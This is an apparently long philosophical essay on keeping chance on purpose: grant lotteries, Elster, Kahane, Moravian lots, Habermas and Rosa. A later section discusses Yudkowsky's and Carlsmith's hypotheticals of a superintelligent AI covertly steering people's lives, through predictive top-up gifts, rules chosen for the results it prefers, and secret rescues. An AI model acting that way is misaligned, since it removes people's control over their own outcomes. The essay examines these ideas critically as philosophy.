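Partial lotteries have spread most visibly in science funding. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) lists the Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, the British Academy and the Swedish research council Formas among the funders that have adopted them. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes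 an attempt to introduce one in a small Canadian program for sleep research. Peyrache also reviews applications for Canada's national health research agency, and noticed that a recent panel was discussing some of them for the fourth or fifth time without having decided to fund them.

In the usual design, reviewers score the proposals, and the funder accepts those above a high threshold, rejects those below a low one, and enters the rest in a draw with equal chances. Funders mainly want to save time. The British government's Metascience Unit, quoted by Goldberg and colleagues, says that panelists can "agree to disagree" about proposals near the funding line and leave the matter to chance. Supporters also hope that a draw will help risky projects and weaken favoritism. Researchers keep most of their reason to write good proposals, because bad ones never reach the draw. Elster feared they would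 lose that reason if funders awarded grants at random.

Goldberg and colleagues cite the British Academy, which extended its trial in 2025 after applicants and award holders became more diverse. Also in 2025, Finn Luebber and colleagues reported on a German funding program that held its draw before peer review. They associated the change with a larger share of women and a lower estimated cost. *‘Lottery First’ methods*, the Research on Research Institute's announcement of a meeting for funders, describes this approach as replacing part of the usual ranking with random selection. An early draw saves more work than a late one, because reviewers need not read the proposals that lose. But it can eliminate the best proposal before anyone has judged it, so nobody can defend an early draw as a way to choose between proposals of equal merit. Savings and diversity are also much easier to measure than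 whether the draw made the science worse.

### The edge of the lottery band

The three-tier design brings back the kind of arbitrary cutoff it was supposed to remove. Goldberg and colleagues illustrate this with eight proposals competing for two grants. The best gets a grant outright, and the next two draw lots for the other, so each has a 50 percent chance. If a reviewer raises the fourth-best proposal's score by one point, it enters the draw. Its chance rises from zero to 33 percent, and the chances of the other two fall from 50 to 33 percent.

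Goldberg and colleagues simulated lotteries with real review scores to find how much a one-point change in a single review could shift a paper's chance of selection. They used papers accepted by two large AI conferences, 3,710 at one and 4,034 at the other, and had the lotteries choose about a tenth of them for a talk. They tested the Swiss foundation's procedure and another recent design. At both conferences, the largest shift was more than 30 percentage points. This is the worst case, but an applicant who misses the draw by one point has reason to complain, and a panel that knows this will go back to arguing about single points.

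Their solution, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes a proposal's chance rise gradually with its score instead of in steps. Suppose four proposals have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and there are two grants. The funder first multiplies the scores by a number that sets how steeply the chances rise, here 2, which gives 0.4, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8. It then subtracts the same amount from each, here 0.6, and treats anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The proposals' chances are therefore 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The funder chooses the amount to subtract so that the chances add up to the number of grants.

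If a reviewer raises the second proposal's score from 0.4 to 0.45, the amount to subtract becomes 0.65. The second proposal's chance rises from 20 to 25 percent, and the third's falls from 80 to 75 percent. A small change in a score never makes a chance jump. To draw the winners, the funder can lay the chances end to end as segments on a line of length 2, pick a random point in the first unit, and fund the two proposals whose segments contain that point and the point one unit farther along.

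Goldberg and colleagues call a lottery L-smooth if changing one review by an amount δ changes everyone's chances by at most Lδ in total. Suppose a funder has k grants for n proposals, each with r reviews, and ranks the proposals by average score on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting the slope, the rate at which a proposal's chance rises with its average score, at Lr/2 guarantees smoothness. The expected loss in total score, compared with funding the top k, is then at most k(1 − k/n)/(2Lr). With 100 proposals, four reviews each, ten grants and L = 1, a reviewer who raises one score by a tenth of the scale can increase that proposal's chance by at most 5 percentage points. The winners' total score would be, on average, at most about 1.1 below that of the top ten, whereas an equal draw among all 100 could lose as much as 9. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no other smooth lottery can do much better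 in the worst case.

Some designs, including the Swiss one, give each proposal a range of plausible scores instead of a single number, and draw lots only where the ranges overlap. A funder might reasonably insist that a proposal should never lose to one whose whole range lies below its own, but this demand can conflict with smoothness. If two ranges are narrow and barely miss each other, a smooth lottery must still give the proposals similar chances, so the clearly worse one will sometimes win. The funder can restore the guarantee by giving up some smoothness. This conflict would not matter much in practice if reviewers disagree as widely as they usually do, since wide ranges mostly overlap.

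A scientist who wins funding with a 20 percent chance has reason for the modesty that Sandel hoped to see in Harvard students, because the same proposal would lose in four out of five draws. But her chance was not a gift in Hauskeller's sense, which requires that a person neither earned a good nor had a right to it. The funder gave her a 20 percent chance because reviewers scored her proposal at 0.4, and would have given her a higher chance for a better proposal. Similarly, in the lotteries of Jain and colleagues, people with weaker claims get a chance because they have a right to one. The scientist did not earn her luck in the draw, but the funder decided in advance how much luck to allow.

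## The objection that chance kept on purpose is no longer unbidden

A researcher who wins a grant in a weighted draw did not choose to win, and nobody at the funder chose her. But the funder chose to hold a draw instead of continuing to rank proposals. Harvard would make the same kind of choice under Sandel's scheme, and so would a couple who ask their clinic to ignore the sex of their embryos. People who keep chance on purpose control where it operates and how much of it there is, so the randomness they keep may lack whatever made it worth keeping.

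### What people settle before the draw

Gataker pointed out in 1619 that casting lots is a deliberate act. He recalls in *A Just Defence of Certain Passages in a former Treatise* (1623) that he first took up the subject in a sermon on the Book of Jonah, where sailors cast lots to find out who has brought a storm on them. Elster revived the point in 1987 and added that somebody always decides to draw. It may be a walker who tosses a coin at a fork in the road, a divorcing couple who agree to toss for custody of their children, or a hospital that draws lots to allocate kidneys.

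Deciding to hold a lottery requires other decisions about how to run it. Elster describes a lottery in which 28 American football teams competed for the right to choose players. The champions had one slip in the hat and the last-placed team had 28. If the teams in between followed the same pattern, the hat held 406 slips, and the last-placed team had a 6.9 percent chance of being drawn first, compared with 0.25 percent for the champions. The league had decided who could enter, at what odds and for what prize, and left only the drawing of the slips to chance.

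Officials can decide even more of the outcome by dividing the pool. In Israel, Elster reports, applicants for public housing got points for dependents, present housing and other circumstances. Those with many points drew lots for the best homes, and those with few drew for the less attractive ones. The draw therefore only determined which flat a family got within the group its points had already set.

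Gataker himself overlooked one of these choices, the matching of results to options, when he argued that lots do not generally show God's particular will. He noticed that people often settle a matter by a past event whose result they do not yet know, and he reasoned that even God cannot change the past. Elster answers that God could still influence the matching. If a coin already lies heads up under a cup, the outcome depends on which of two brothers gets heads, and they may not have settled that yet.

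People cannot escape these choices by drawing lots to make them. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Lottery in Babylon", which Elster discusses, a society leaves nearly everything to chance, including the use of chance itself. But a draw to decide whether to hold another draw also needs odds and a list of possible results.

### Kahane's charge of self-defeat

Kahane objects that people who act to preserve the unbidden, perhaps by forbidding a technology, are exercising mastery themselves, because "to choose to master chance is still to choose". Although their choice is second-order, he concludes that only complete passivity could fully respect the unbidden.

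The couple at the clinic can no longer leave the outcome to chance without choosing to, as their grandparents could. Once a laboratory has tested their embryos, reading the results and refusing to read them are both decisions. A law against reading the results would only move the decision to the legislature.

Kahane also suspects the motives of people who oppose enhancement. To him, they seem to want to control technology and social change, and perhaps to impose their fears on others. He finds more mastery in this than in parents who select genes for a child's benefit, because those parents are trying to serve the child's welfare, a standard they did not invent.

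Kahane uses three imagined cases to test how far anyone would go for the sake of the unbidden. A lottery could decide whom people marry. A government could make contraception compulsory but give it random flaws, so that conception would always be possible but never predictable. Or parents could give up the present "highly limited" genetic lottery for a proper one, in which nobody could foresee whether a child would be black or white, tall or short. All three would increase the role of chance, yet Kahane trusts that nobody thinks families are worse for lacking them. He suspects that opponents of enhancement are attached to "a very predictable and familiar kind of unpredictability".

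The cases prove less than this, because each of them takes away something besides control over the outcome. Marriage by lottery removes the freedom to choose a partner, and compulsory contraception removes the freedom to refuse it. A proper genetic lottery would reduce the likeness between parents and children. Elster mentions a similar idea, randomly switching babies among families at birth, which would give children equal opportunities. Its obvious fault is violating the autonomy of families, and a person can object to that without any view about chance.

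The natural genetic lottery is also random within a limited range. Even without the exchange of segments between chromosomes, one couple could conceive about 70 trillion genetically different children (2²³ × 2²³), but all of them would be made from the parents' own genes. In this respect conception resembles a partial lottery. Someone who likes that arrangement is no more inconsistent than a university that would draw lots among qualified applicants but not among the general public.

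Kahane's cases refute the view that more chance is always better, but Sandel need not hold that view. Hauskeller, who defends Sandel, quotes Voltaire's remark that the happy man stays in his place and guards what he has. People can look after an old wood they love without wanting trees everywhere. However, this defense assumes that the familiar amount of chance is worth guarding, and familiarity is poor evidence of that. As Kahane points out, the genetic lottery evolved because it produces variation effectively, not to teach parents humility.

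### Goods that people cannot aim at

The purpose of the draw raises another difficulty. In an article and a book chapter both titled *States that are essentially by-products*, Elster discusses by-products besides self-respect, such as spontaneity. A dinner guest who resolves to be spontaneous and keeps checking whether he is succeeding is not being spontaneous. In the article, Elster calls such attempts an excess of will and a form of hubris. Sandel accuses parents who design their children of hubris, but on Elster's account the charge also fits parents who leave a child's traits to chance in order to become humble themselves.

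Elster's class of fifty, in which the teacher lowers one A paper in ten to a B at random, shows how this kind of plan fails. Suppose that 20 papers deserve an A and 15 a B. The teacher lowers two of the As, so 17 students get a B. A student who earned her B can tell herself that hers may be one of the two lowered papers, but the chance is only 2 in 17, or about 12 percent. To raise it to 50 percent, the teacher would have to lower 15 of the 20 As, and grades would then be a very poor measure of anyone's work. In either case, the teacher already knows the correct grades.

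A teacher who grades badly by accident may do more for students' self-respect than one who does it on purpose. Elster notes that people find a poor grade or a missed promotion easier to bear when they can blame bias, corruption or incompetence. He also cites psychological studies which suggest that people are dissatisfied when they lose under a fair procedure, contrary to the popular view that they would rather lose fairly. A naturally imperfect system can therefore protect the losers as a side effect, but a system made imperfect for their sake can't, because they know that a better answer exists and somebody is keeping it from them.

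Elster found a commercial version of this on a denim jacket he bought in San Francisco. The label read, "Any defect or fault in this garment is intentional and part of the design." He thought the label summed up some of the morally and intellectually repellent features of his society. A buyer can forgive a crooked seam in a cheap jacket more easily than a maker who could have sewn it straight and wants credit for not doing so.

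This argument gets stronger as prediction improves. An employer who draws lots today because careful screening costs too much has a naturally imperfect system, and the applicants may be glad of it. If a program can screen them accurately for a few cents each, the same draw becomes a deliberate imperfection. Elster doubts that applicants would ask for a lottery if screening cost nothing. A reliable ranking of able teenagers would also turn Sandel's admissions lottery into a deliberate imperfection, because Harvard could no longer truthfully tell the applicants who lost that it had no better way to choose.

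English parliamentary elections before the Civil War look like a counterexample, because the justices who proposed drawing lots at Chelmsford wanted to protect the candidates' reputations. Elster answers that nobody had wanted a contest. Ideally a man stood only if he was certain of selection, so extra candidates meant that somebody had misunderstood or failed to coordinate. One candidate refused the justices' offer so that people would not think the freeholders, who had the vote, had rejected him because of rumors about him.

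The elections limit Elster's conclusion more than he allows. A vote would have shown which man the county preferred, and the justices proposed a draw that would hide this, partly for the candidates' sake. It could work because nobody had counted any votes and both men might prefer not to know. So a deliberate draw can sometimes protect people's self-respect, if they agree to it before anyone knows how they compare. Elster's teacher introduces chance too late, after grading the papers.

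### Choosing a draw without choosing its result

Defenders of deliberate chance reply that people who choose to hold a draw still do not choose its result. Elster explains, for example, that in medical research a doctor who decides which patients get a new treatment may unconsciously pick the healthier ones and so make the treatment look better than it is. A random draw prevents this bias even though the doctor chose to randomize, wrote the procedure and perhaps ran the program, because the comparison requires only that she not choose the individual patients.

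Uncertainty about one's own life can survive being chosen in the same way. Elster says he would prefer a shorter life expectancy with a wide spread to a longer life whose last day he knew in advance. If someone offered him that choice and he took the uncertain life, he still would not know when he would die, even though he had chosen not to know.

Kahane's own remarks about respect for other people support this reply. Kahane thinks that people acknowledge something outside their own will whenever they hold back and let others decide for themselves. A father who could pressure his grown daughter into medicine may decide to leave her career to her. That is a second-order choice too, but if she becomes a carpenter, nobody would say that he chose carpentry. If his restraint leaves her free, then choosing not to control an outcome can't simply be another way of controlling it. Kahane can fairly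 say that the father was not passive, but that isn't what matters to the daughter.

Gataker describes a case that shows one limit of this reply. The Roman emperor Heliogabalus liked to hand out lots, some gifts and some burdens, so unequal that they made some people's fortunes and ruined others. He did not choose who would be ruined, but his guests were entirely in his power, since he had decided that they would play and what they could lose. Elster treats such lotteries as caprice, in contrast to those that are part of a settled social order. Freedom from another's will therefore depends on who controls the procedure. An Athenian juror, whom the city chose by lot under known rules, had more of that freedom than the emperor's guests did.

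Responsibility is a harder case. Sandel valued chance partly because it limits what people have to answer for. A couple who could have tested an embryo for a fatal disease but left the matter to luck cannot tell their sick child that nobody could have done anything, because they chose the risk even though they did not choose the disease. Kahane regards the weight of this responsibility as a reality outside the parents' will, so they do not lose touch with the unbidden. They do lose the innocence of earlier parents, and a lottery cannot restore it because the alternative remains known and available. This loss hardly matters for a trait like eye color.

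### People who inherit the draw

A defender may also say that only the founders chose the procedure. A third-generation Aleatorian did not vote for the Total Social Lottery. She grows up with it as other people grow up with a monarchy, so both the draw and its results are relatively unbidden to her.

This argument proves too much, since a designed child's genes are relatively unbidden too, and by that standard nobody would have to keep any chance for her sake. She still differs from the Aleatorian because her parents picked what she would get, whereas the founders of a lottery do not pick what any particular descendant will get. But somebody may still have picked every option in the lottery's pool, as in Sandel's imaginary clinic that hands out clones at random.

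Inheriting a practice helps more with goods that people cannot get by aiming at them. According to Elster, the Athenian practice of choosing officials by lot may have had a religious origin and later became wholly secular. If so, later citizens could enjoy political benefits from a practice their ancestors had adopted for a different reason. The founders of a designed society, however, would probably record their reasons. Descendants who read that the draw exists to make them humble would be in much the same position as the students who know about the altered grades. If they read that it exists to treat equal claims equally, they can accept it for that reason, and some of them may also become humbler.

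The living cannot leave all the responsibility with the dead. As long as they can abolish the lottery, they are choosing to keep it.

### Tying one's own hands

A binding commitment is meant to remove this continuing choice. Elster compares lotteries with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not steer toward the Sirens. In both cases people use reason to decide that reason will not make the final choice. But Ulysses knew what he ought to do and did not trust himself to do it, while people usually draw lots because there is no right decision. Someone who wants to preserve chance after prediction has become accurate is closer to Ulysses, because she could find the better option and expects to be tempted by it.

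Suppose the couple ask the clinic to erase the information about sex before anyone reads it. They are then in nearly the same position as their grandparents were. They remember making the arrangement, but they have nothing left to decide during the pregnancy, and the child's sex will be news to everyone.

Kahane would object that a mature person accepts limits she cannot change, which is different from imposing arbitrary limits on herself. But he also worries about the spoiled child whose every wish comes true at once, and who loses sight of a world that resists him. Chosen limits can supply some of that resistance. Mountaineers who climb without bottled oxygen have chosen their difficulty, but the air on the summit is as thin for them as if bottled oxygen had never been invented. The limit isn't arbitrary to them either, because it is part of the kind of climb they value.

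A commitment that one couple make for themselves raises few problems. But if a legislature ordered every clinic to erase the results, it would impose its will on parents who wanted to know them. The law would make chance harder to escape by giving some people more control over others, which is the mastery that Kahane suspects in opponents of enhancement. A separate problem is how long any such commitment would last if people wanted to undo it.

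### Lots cast for God's answer

The Moravians had a fuller answer to the objection than any of these. *Interchangeable Bodies* (Douma-Kaelin, 2021), a history of marriage in their eighteenth-century church, describes how they used lots to approve marriages. Men and women could tell the congregation's leaders that they wished to marry, and a man could suggest a particular woman. The leaders prayed about the match and drew a slip marked yes or no, or a blank one, which meant not yet. A couple who married without the Lot's approval had to leave the church. Under the church's instructions, a woman was always free to refuse a proposal, though opponents spread rumors that members had to marry whomever the church picked.

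Much of this was human choice. In *Decision by Lot*, Hart quotes the historian Adelaide Fries, who explains that only the Board of Elders could use the lot, and that before using it the elders came as near to a conclusion as they felt able to. According to Historic Bethlehem's *Love, Lust, and Marriage with the Moravians* (2024), the process began with a man's wish to marry, and the church then helped him find a suitable woman. Church leaders also planned international marriages for missionaries. Douma-Kaelin reports that in 1767 Bishop Benjamin Latrobe listed nearly twenty women in Yorkshire whom he thought fit to send abroad. He noted that Esther Wilson, aged 31, could spin and sew. She was one of the few selected, and traveled to Saxony to marry a man with whom she served as a missionary in the Caribbean.

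The elders could also ask about one option after another. Historic Bethabara's *Season 1, Episode 1* recounts that when they were choosing a site for Salem, North Carolina, they drew lots on the places they had suggested and none was approved. Some of the brethren rode out again and found another, and that evening "He approved". If one of three equally likely slips meant yes, elders who proposed five sites in turn would have an 87 percent chance of getting approval for at least one (1 − (2/3)⁵). They could be fairly sure of building somewhere they liked, but they couldn't know which site it would be.

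None of this troubled believers, because they thought God was answering them, and deciding to ask a question does not make someone the author of the answer. A secular society that copied their use of paper slips would have no one to answer its questions.

Other Christians thought that even asking could be presumptuous. Gataker held that people could lawfully use a lot to learn God's will only when God had expressly commanded it, and that otherwise they were superstitiously tempting him. Thomas Aquinas was slightly more lenient and allowed it in urgent need, with due reverence. Elster groups such lots with ordeals and duels, as devices for forcing God's hand. This is close to a religious form of Kahane's objection, since people who appear to submit are demanding a reply at a time and on terms they have chosen. Elster also mentions someone in seventeenth-century England who opened the Bible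 at random for guidance and found a passage that forbade the practice.

Gataker thought most lots carried no special message. In a letter at the front of Gataker's *Just Defence*, his friend Daniel Featley calls it "a temerarious [rash] and groundless assertion" to see more of God's immediate work in a lot than in other natural accidents. Gataker also asked why people who took a lot as God's sentence were so careful about whom they admitted to it. The Moravian elders were careful in this way, which suggests that they trusted the lot most when they could accept either answer.

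Their practice did avoid the problem of by-products. They drew lots to find out what God wanted, and submission followed from that belief. Douma-Kaelin notes that the drawing also let the community demonstrate its reliance on God, so they did care about its effect on themselves. But a secular couple who drew lots only to feel humble would have no belief to produce that feeling, and would need some other reason for the draw, such as fairness.

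### What each good requires

Of the goods that chance provides, fairness is the easiest to keep on purpose. Two people with equal claims can toss a coin just to be fair, and the toss is still fair. Surprise is nearly as easy to keep, since the outcome only has to be unforeseen. For a child to be nobody's product, nobody can choose her traits, but people can still choose to leave those traits to chance.

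One kind of humility is knowing that luck helped. A winner can learn this whether or not somebody arranged the draw, though the experiments on pride suggest that the lesson is unreliable. The other kind involves gratitude. Hauskeller argues that people can be grateful for undeserved goods even when there is no giver, so the winner of a secular draw has something to be grateful for. But he doubts that anyone can teach gratitude, since children can learn to say thank you without meaning it, and an institution can at most give people an occasion to feel grateful.

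Parents who decline to choose their child's genes learn restraint, which is admirable but differs from living with something they could never have controlled. Kahane thinks that parenthood opens people to the unbidden mainly through the child's developing will, and much less through traits like eye color. If he is right, parents who select genes will still face much they did not choose, and those who keep the genetic lottery on purpose will gain less humility from it than Sandel hoped.

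Solidarity through insurance requires only shared ignorance. The table lists what each good requires of the outcome and whether the procedure must also be unchosen.

| Good | What the outcome must be like | Must the procedure be unchosen too? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment of equal claims | Neither the claimants nor the person in charge can foresee or steer it | No |
| Freedom from another's will | Nobody with power over the person chooses it | No, but no one person may control the procedure |
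| Being nobody's product | Nobody chooses the person's traits | No, provided nobody has designed the options in the pool |
| Humility of the successful | The winner owes it partly to something other than his own doing | No, but the draw needs another purpose besides humility |
| Humility of parents | The parents do not choose it | Partly, since parents who could have chosen know that they held back |
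| Surprise | The person concerned does not foresee it | No |
| Limits on responsibility | Nobody concerned could have controlled it | Yes, at least when the stakes are serious |
| Solidarity through shared risk | Nobody in the pool can predict it | No, provided nobody can look in private |

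## The case for fixed rules instead of draws

A lottery stops other people from choosing what a person gets, but it does not let her choose it either. An Aleatorian who draws five years in the mine has no official to blame, yet nothing she did could have changed the result. Some writers therefore think lotteries are the wrong remedy for too much control. They would rather have the powerful set a few general rules and then leave people's lives alone.

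Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for fixed rules in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He begins with the legal doctrine that courts should follow earlier decisions, even though later judges often know more. He had thought this was just reverence for the past until he learned that it makes the law predictable. Unlike an engineer, who should look for the best solution every time, a judge has to keep the rules steady so that other people can make contracts and plans.

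Yudkowsky then asks how a far more intelligent agent could help people without taking over their lives. Human helpers have only loose control over the outcome, so they leave people plenty to decide. A superintelligence might leave them nothing to decide. Its help could be so strong that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, or so reliable that they stop trying, as some heirs with a hundred million dollars in trust do. It could perhaps hide how reliable it was, but Yudkowsky thinks people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

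### The gift of $250 and the gift of $1,000,000

In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI knows a woman's mind and circumstances well enough to forecast that she will earn $999,750. To make sure she has at least $1,000,000, it gives her $250 and leaves. Although she seems to have made 99.975 percent of the money herself, she would have had a million dollars even if she had been going to do nothing, because the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole amount.

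Another AI also wants her to have at least $1,000,000, but it gives her the full sum outright and leaves her to earn anything beyond it. She earns her $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750. This AI gives her 4,000 times as much, yet it steers her less, because each dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total.

Now suppose the AI gave her the million to bring her total to exactly $1,999,750. The gift and the total are the same as before, but the AI would have given her more if she had been going to earn less. Yudkowsky accepts that the advantage of the larger gift then disappears. The table shows the totals for other levels of earnings.

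| Her own earnings | Total if the AI tops her up to at least $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 | Total if the AI aims at exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 | $1,999,750 |

Yudkowsky presents this as a dialogue. A skeptic points out that the AI gave her $250 and left, and that if she had then stopped working, she would have had only $250. The reply is that the AI set the size of the gift by predicting her decision, so we should compare the outcome with a world in which she decides differently and the AI predicts that. Yudkowsky reasons the same way about Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box based on its prediction of what a person will choose.

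The skeptic also finds it odd to care how an AI reached a decision if it would have done the same thing anyway. Yudkowsky replies that the method matters when it is part of the point. He would care whether he had made his own fortune, but not who cured cancer. A commenter on the essay frames the issue more clearly by asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. This removes much of the oddness, because two AIs that would act differently in those cases have different policies, even if they happen to give the same gift.

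Another commenter objects that her decision still matters a great deal when the AI tops her up, because working and getting rich is a different life from idling and getting rich. That is true of her life as a whole, but she was working to have more money, and her work had no effect on how much she had.

Her influence over her total income depends on whether the AI adjusts its gift to her earnings, and randomness doesn't change that. Suppose the AI rolls a die to pick a total between one and six million dollars, then tops her earnings up to that figure. Nobody chose the total, but she can't change it unless she earns more than that. If the AI instead gives her the amount on the die and lets her add her earnings, every dollar she earns raises her total. Aleatoria's Lifestyle Packages are like the first case, because they fix people's income no matter how well those people work.

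Welfare systems face a more ordinary version of the same choice. A benefit that tops up everyone's income to a minimum shrinks by a dollar for every dollar they earn below it, while an unconditional income stays the same. One commenter strongly prefers fixed rules for such payments to having an official decide, case by case, whether the money would help or only encourage the claimant to laze around the house.

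### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky expects that people would pray to anything that resembled a god. They do not pray to gravity to spare their airplanes, because they know how it works and that it applies to everyone alike. Instead, they learn its laws and build wings. The least harmful help he can think of is therefore a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, in which nobody adjusts individual lives.

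Yudkowsky had already described such a world in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), where he imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules, becomes "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishes when people no longer need it. He did not want to program this picture into an AI, because he thought the AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The economist Robin Hanson objected, rather as Kahane might, that people would still live under the control of an AI somebody else had chosen for them. Yudkowsky replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy.

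Fixed rules share one of the main advantages of a lottery, since both stop officials from favoring particular people. In one commenter's example, a good person driving carelessly hits a loathsome person driving carefully, and a court that follows its rules makes the good person pay. Unlike a draw for jobs, rules also give people a reason to prepare, because anyone who passes a published test can practice the trade she has learned.

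But fixed rules work badly when claims are equal. If two patients need the same kidney equally, a rule that gives it to whoever comes first in the alphabet is stable and simple, but it is unfair to people whose names come late in the alphabet, whereas a coin toss gives both patients the same chance.

### When the rule-maker can foresee the results

An AI that can forecast one woman's income might also forecast what everybody would do under each possible set of rules. If it picks the rules whose results it likes best, it has chosen the results too, like the AI that aimed at exactly $1,999,750. One commenter wants "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up."

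Simple rules partly protect people from an AI that wants to steer their careers. A rulebook of a million words holds about ten million bits of information, at ten bits a word. Deciding separately which of two jobs each of eight billion people will do would take eight billion bits. An AI that could change only the rulebook could therefore choose at most about one in 800 of these careers at will, however well it could predict them. This limit doesn't protect any particular person, because an AI that cared about one woman's career could still look for a harmless-looking rule that would lead her into medicine.

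The AI could also forecast less. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the speaker who objects to the $250 would accept it from an AI that had predicted the outcome in less detail. An AI could compare rules by their average effects, just as a legislator might know that a speed limit will save about a thousand lives without knowing whose. If several rulebooks looked equally good, it could even choose one by lot.

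The philosopher Joe Carlsmith denies that foresight takes away anyone's freedom. His essay *On the abolition of man*, part of a 2024 series on AI and the control of others, answers C. S. Lewis's argument that a generation able to choose its descendants' values would leave them weaker and less free. Carlsmith imagines that he can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whoever he creates will get a machine that can make paperclips or joy. He creates Bob because he foresees that Bob will make joy.

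Carlsmith thinks Bob is as free as anyone. Bob can deliberate for as long as he likes, nobody threatens him, and he makes joy because he loves it. A person who learned that a powerful being had created her for the sake of her present goals could still quit her job or join the circus, since her body, brain and circumstances would not have changed. Carlsmith adds that fundamental randomness in nature would not make anyone freer. He repeats the point about God in *On green*, another essay in the series, where he argues that if God left his creatures' values to a random-number generator, their values would come from the generator and the creatures still would not have made themselves.

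Carlsmith argues persuasively that Bob chooses freely, but Yudkowsky is worried about whether Bob controls the result. By Yudkowsky's test he doesn't, and neither did the woman who received $250. If Bob had been going to make paperclips, Carlsmith would have foreseen it and created somebody else, so the machine would have made joy either way. Bob may not mind, because he wants what his creator wanted, but people who want something different from the rule-maker have more to lose.

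### Are good rules too complicated?

A rule such as "nobody dies by accident" is more complicated than gravity, because somebody has to decide what counts as an accident. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* fears that good rules would be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them, and that people would then be living under an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. The commenter suggests that the rules might work better if they seemed like a person, since human brains are good at predicting people.

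One reply is that rules can be easy to predict without being simple. A judge's reasoning is far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism, but people find it easier to follow because their own minds work in a similar way. Another reply is that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. An AI that understood people well could require the rules it designs to be easy to understand.

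These replies are sound as far as they go, but keeping rules simple means giving up some fairness. Yudkowsky says that modern legal systems already fail his test, since nobody can know all the regulations. One commenter proposes that a person should be able to read the whole law in a month, with eight hours of sleep a night. At 250 words a minute, that would still allow about seven million words, far more than anyone could remember. Another commenter claims that the best tax code would take about a page, and someone replies that the rules for a single popular American tax credit already take several. Much of that length exists to treat different cases differently. An AI that had to keep its rules short would have to accept some results it knew were unfair.

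### Habermas and a start that nobody designed

Yudkowsky's proposal is about people who already exist, while the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was concerned with how people come to exist. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, he argued that no one should control another person's genetic starting point. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, explains that for Habermas, people can see themselves as authors of their own lives, and as one another's equals, only if no one designed their genetic endowment. Parents also shape a child through her upbringing, but she can argue with it and later reject part of it, which she cannot do with her genes. Habermas allows genetic treatment of disease, because parents can assume that the child would agree to it.

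Critics have accused Habermas of exaggerating what genes do, since genes and surroundings interact in complicated ways and a designed child would still be partly a surprise. Wienmeister thinks this criticism misses the point, because Habermas is asking how people understand themselves, and the exact influence of genes does not settle that. Habermas concedes that a person who knows she was designed need not feel alienated from herself, and says only that nobody can rule out a clash between her intentions and her parents'. This is a more cautious claim than his talk of a necessary condition, and it gives parents a reason to choose carefully more than a reason never to choose.

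A random draw would satisfy Habermas quite well. Wienmeister stresses that Habermas wants to preserve the way human traits come about rather than any particular traits. If a clinic picks an embryo by lot, the child has no designer whose plan she must fulfill or resist. But the draw has to be real, because a technician who ran the program several times and kept the result with the tall child would be designing her.

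A fixed rule, by contrast, would meet his demand only if it kept parents from choosing their children's traits. A law that let all parents buy any trait at a published price would be stable and easy to understand, but it would leave every child's starting point up to her parents.

### Rosa and a world that answers

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa wants people to experience resonance, which dice cannot provide. He means a relation in which something outside a person moves her, she responds, and the encounter changes her. In *The Uncontrollability of the World*, published in English in 2020, he argues that modern people try to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful, and that a world wholly under control would lack resonance. His opening example is snowfall, which nobody can order or hold on to.

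For Rosa, resonance needs things that people can approach without fully controlling. A poem will not move someone who cannot read its language. He distinguishes this partial control from mere contingency. A die is uncontrollable, but it does not respond to anything the player does. A draw can lead people to something that resonates with them, but they do not resonate with the draw itself. A shuffled playlist, for example, may bring a listener to a song she would never have picked, but if she is moved, it is by the song rather than the shuffling.

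Fixed rules come closer than draws to what Rosa wants. Carlsmith's *On green* describes similar pleasures, such as conversation, surfing and dancing with a partner, in which people enjoy dealing with something they have not mastered. A wave follows laws that nobody changes for the surfer, so she can learn to ride it, and it will still surprise her. An AI that flattened each wave to suit her ability would take away both the learning and the surprise. An AI that picked the waves by lot but still held her upright would be no better.

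### Limits that an advanced society might set itself

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a society in which such limits would have to be deliberate. In this "post-instrumental" condition, people's efforts are no longer needed for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, tiny robots could train people's muscles while they slept, and brain editing could replace study. Bostrom thinks AI could then give people "artificial purpose" by designing challenges for them.

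In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom's book mentions only in passing, which is to have zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls on Everest really dies. Alexander asks what should happen if a climber lying in a crevasse regrets her choice and begs for rescue. Climbers could agree on a safe word beforehand, but then some would want zones without one, and he finds it hard to say whether those should be legal.

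A zone without rescue is a fixed rule in Yudkowsky's sense, because it applies to every climber and doesn't depend on a forecast. If an AI secretly caught everyone who fell, the climb would be like the gift of $250. The climber would feel that her skill was keeping her alive, though she would have survived without it.

Alexander also describes a case where fixed rules are not enough. If science fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict how much every weightlifter would lift, and competitions would be dull. He imagines a zone where nobody has this knowledge and everyone lives in "a randomly selected biological body". The draw makes each lifter's starting point unpredictable, and after that the lifters depend on their own training.

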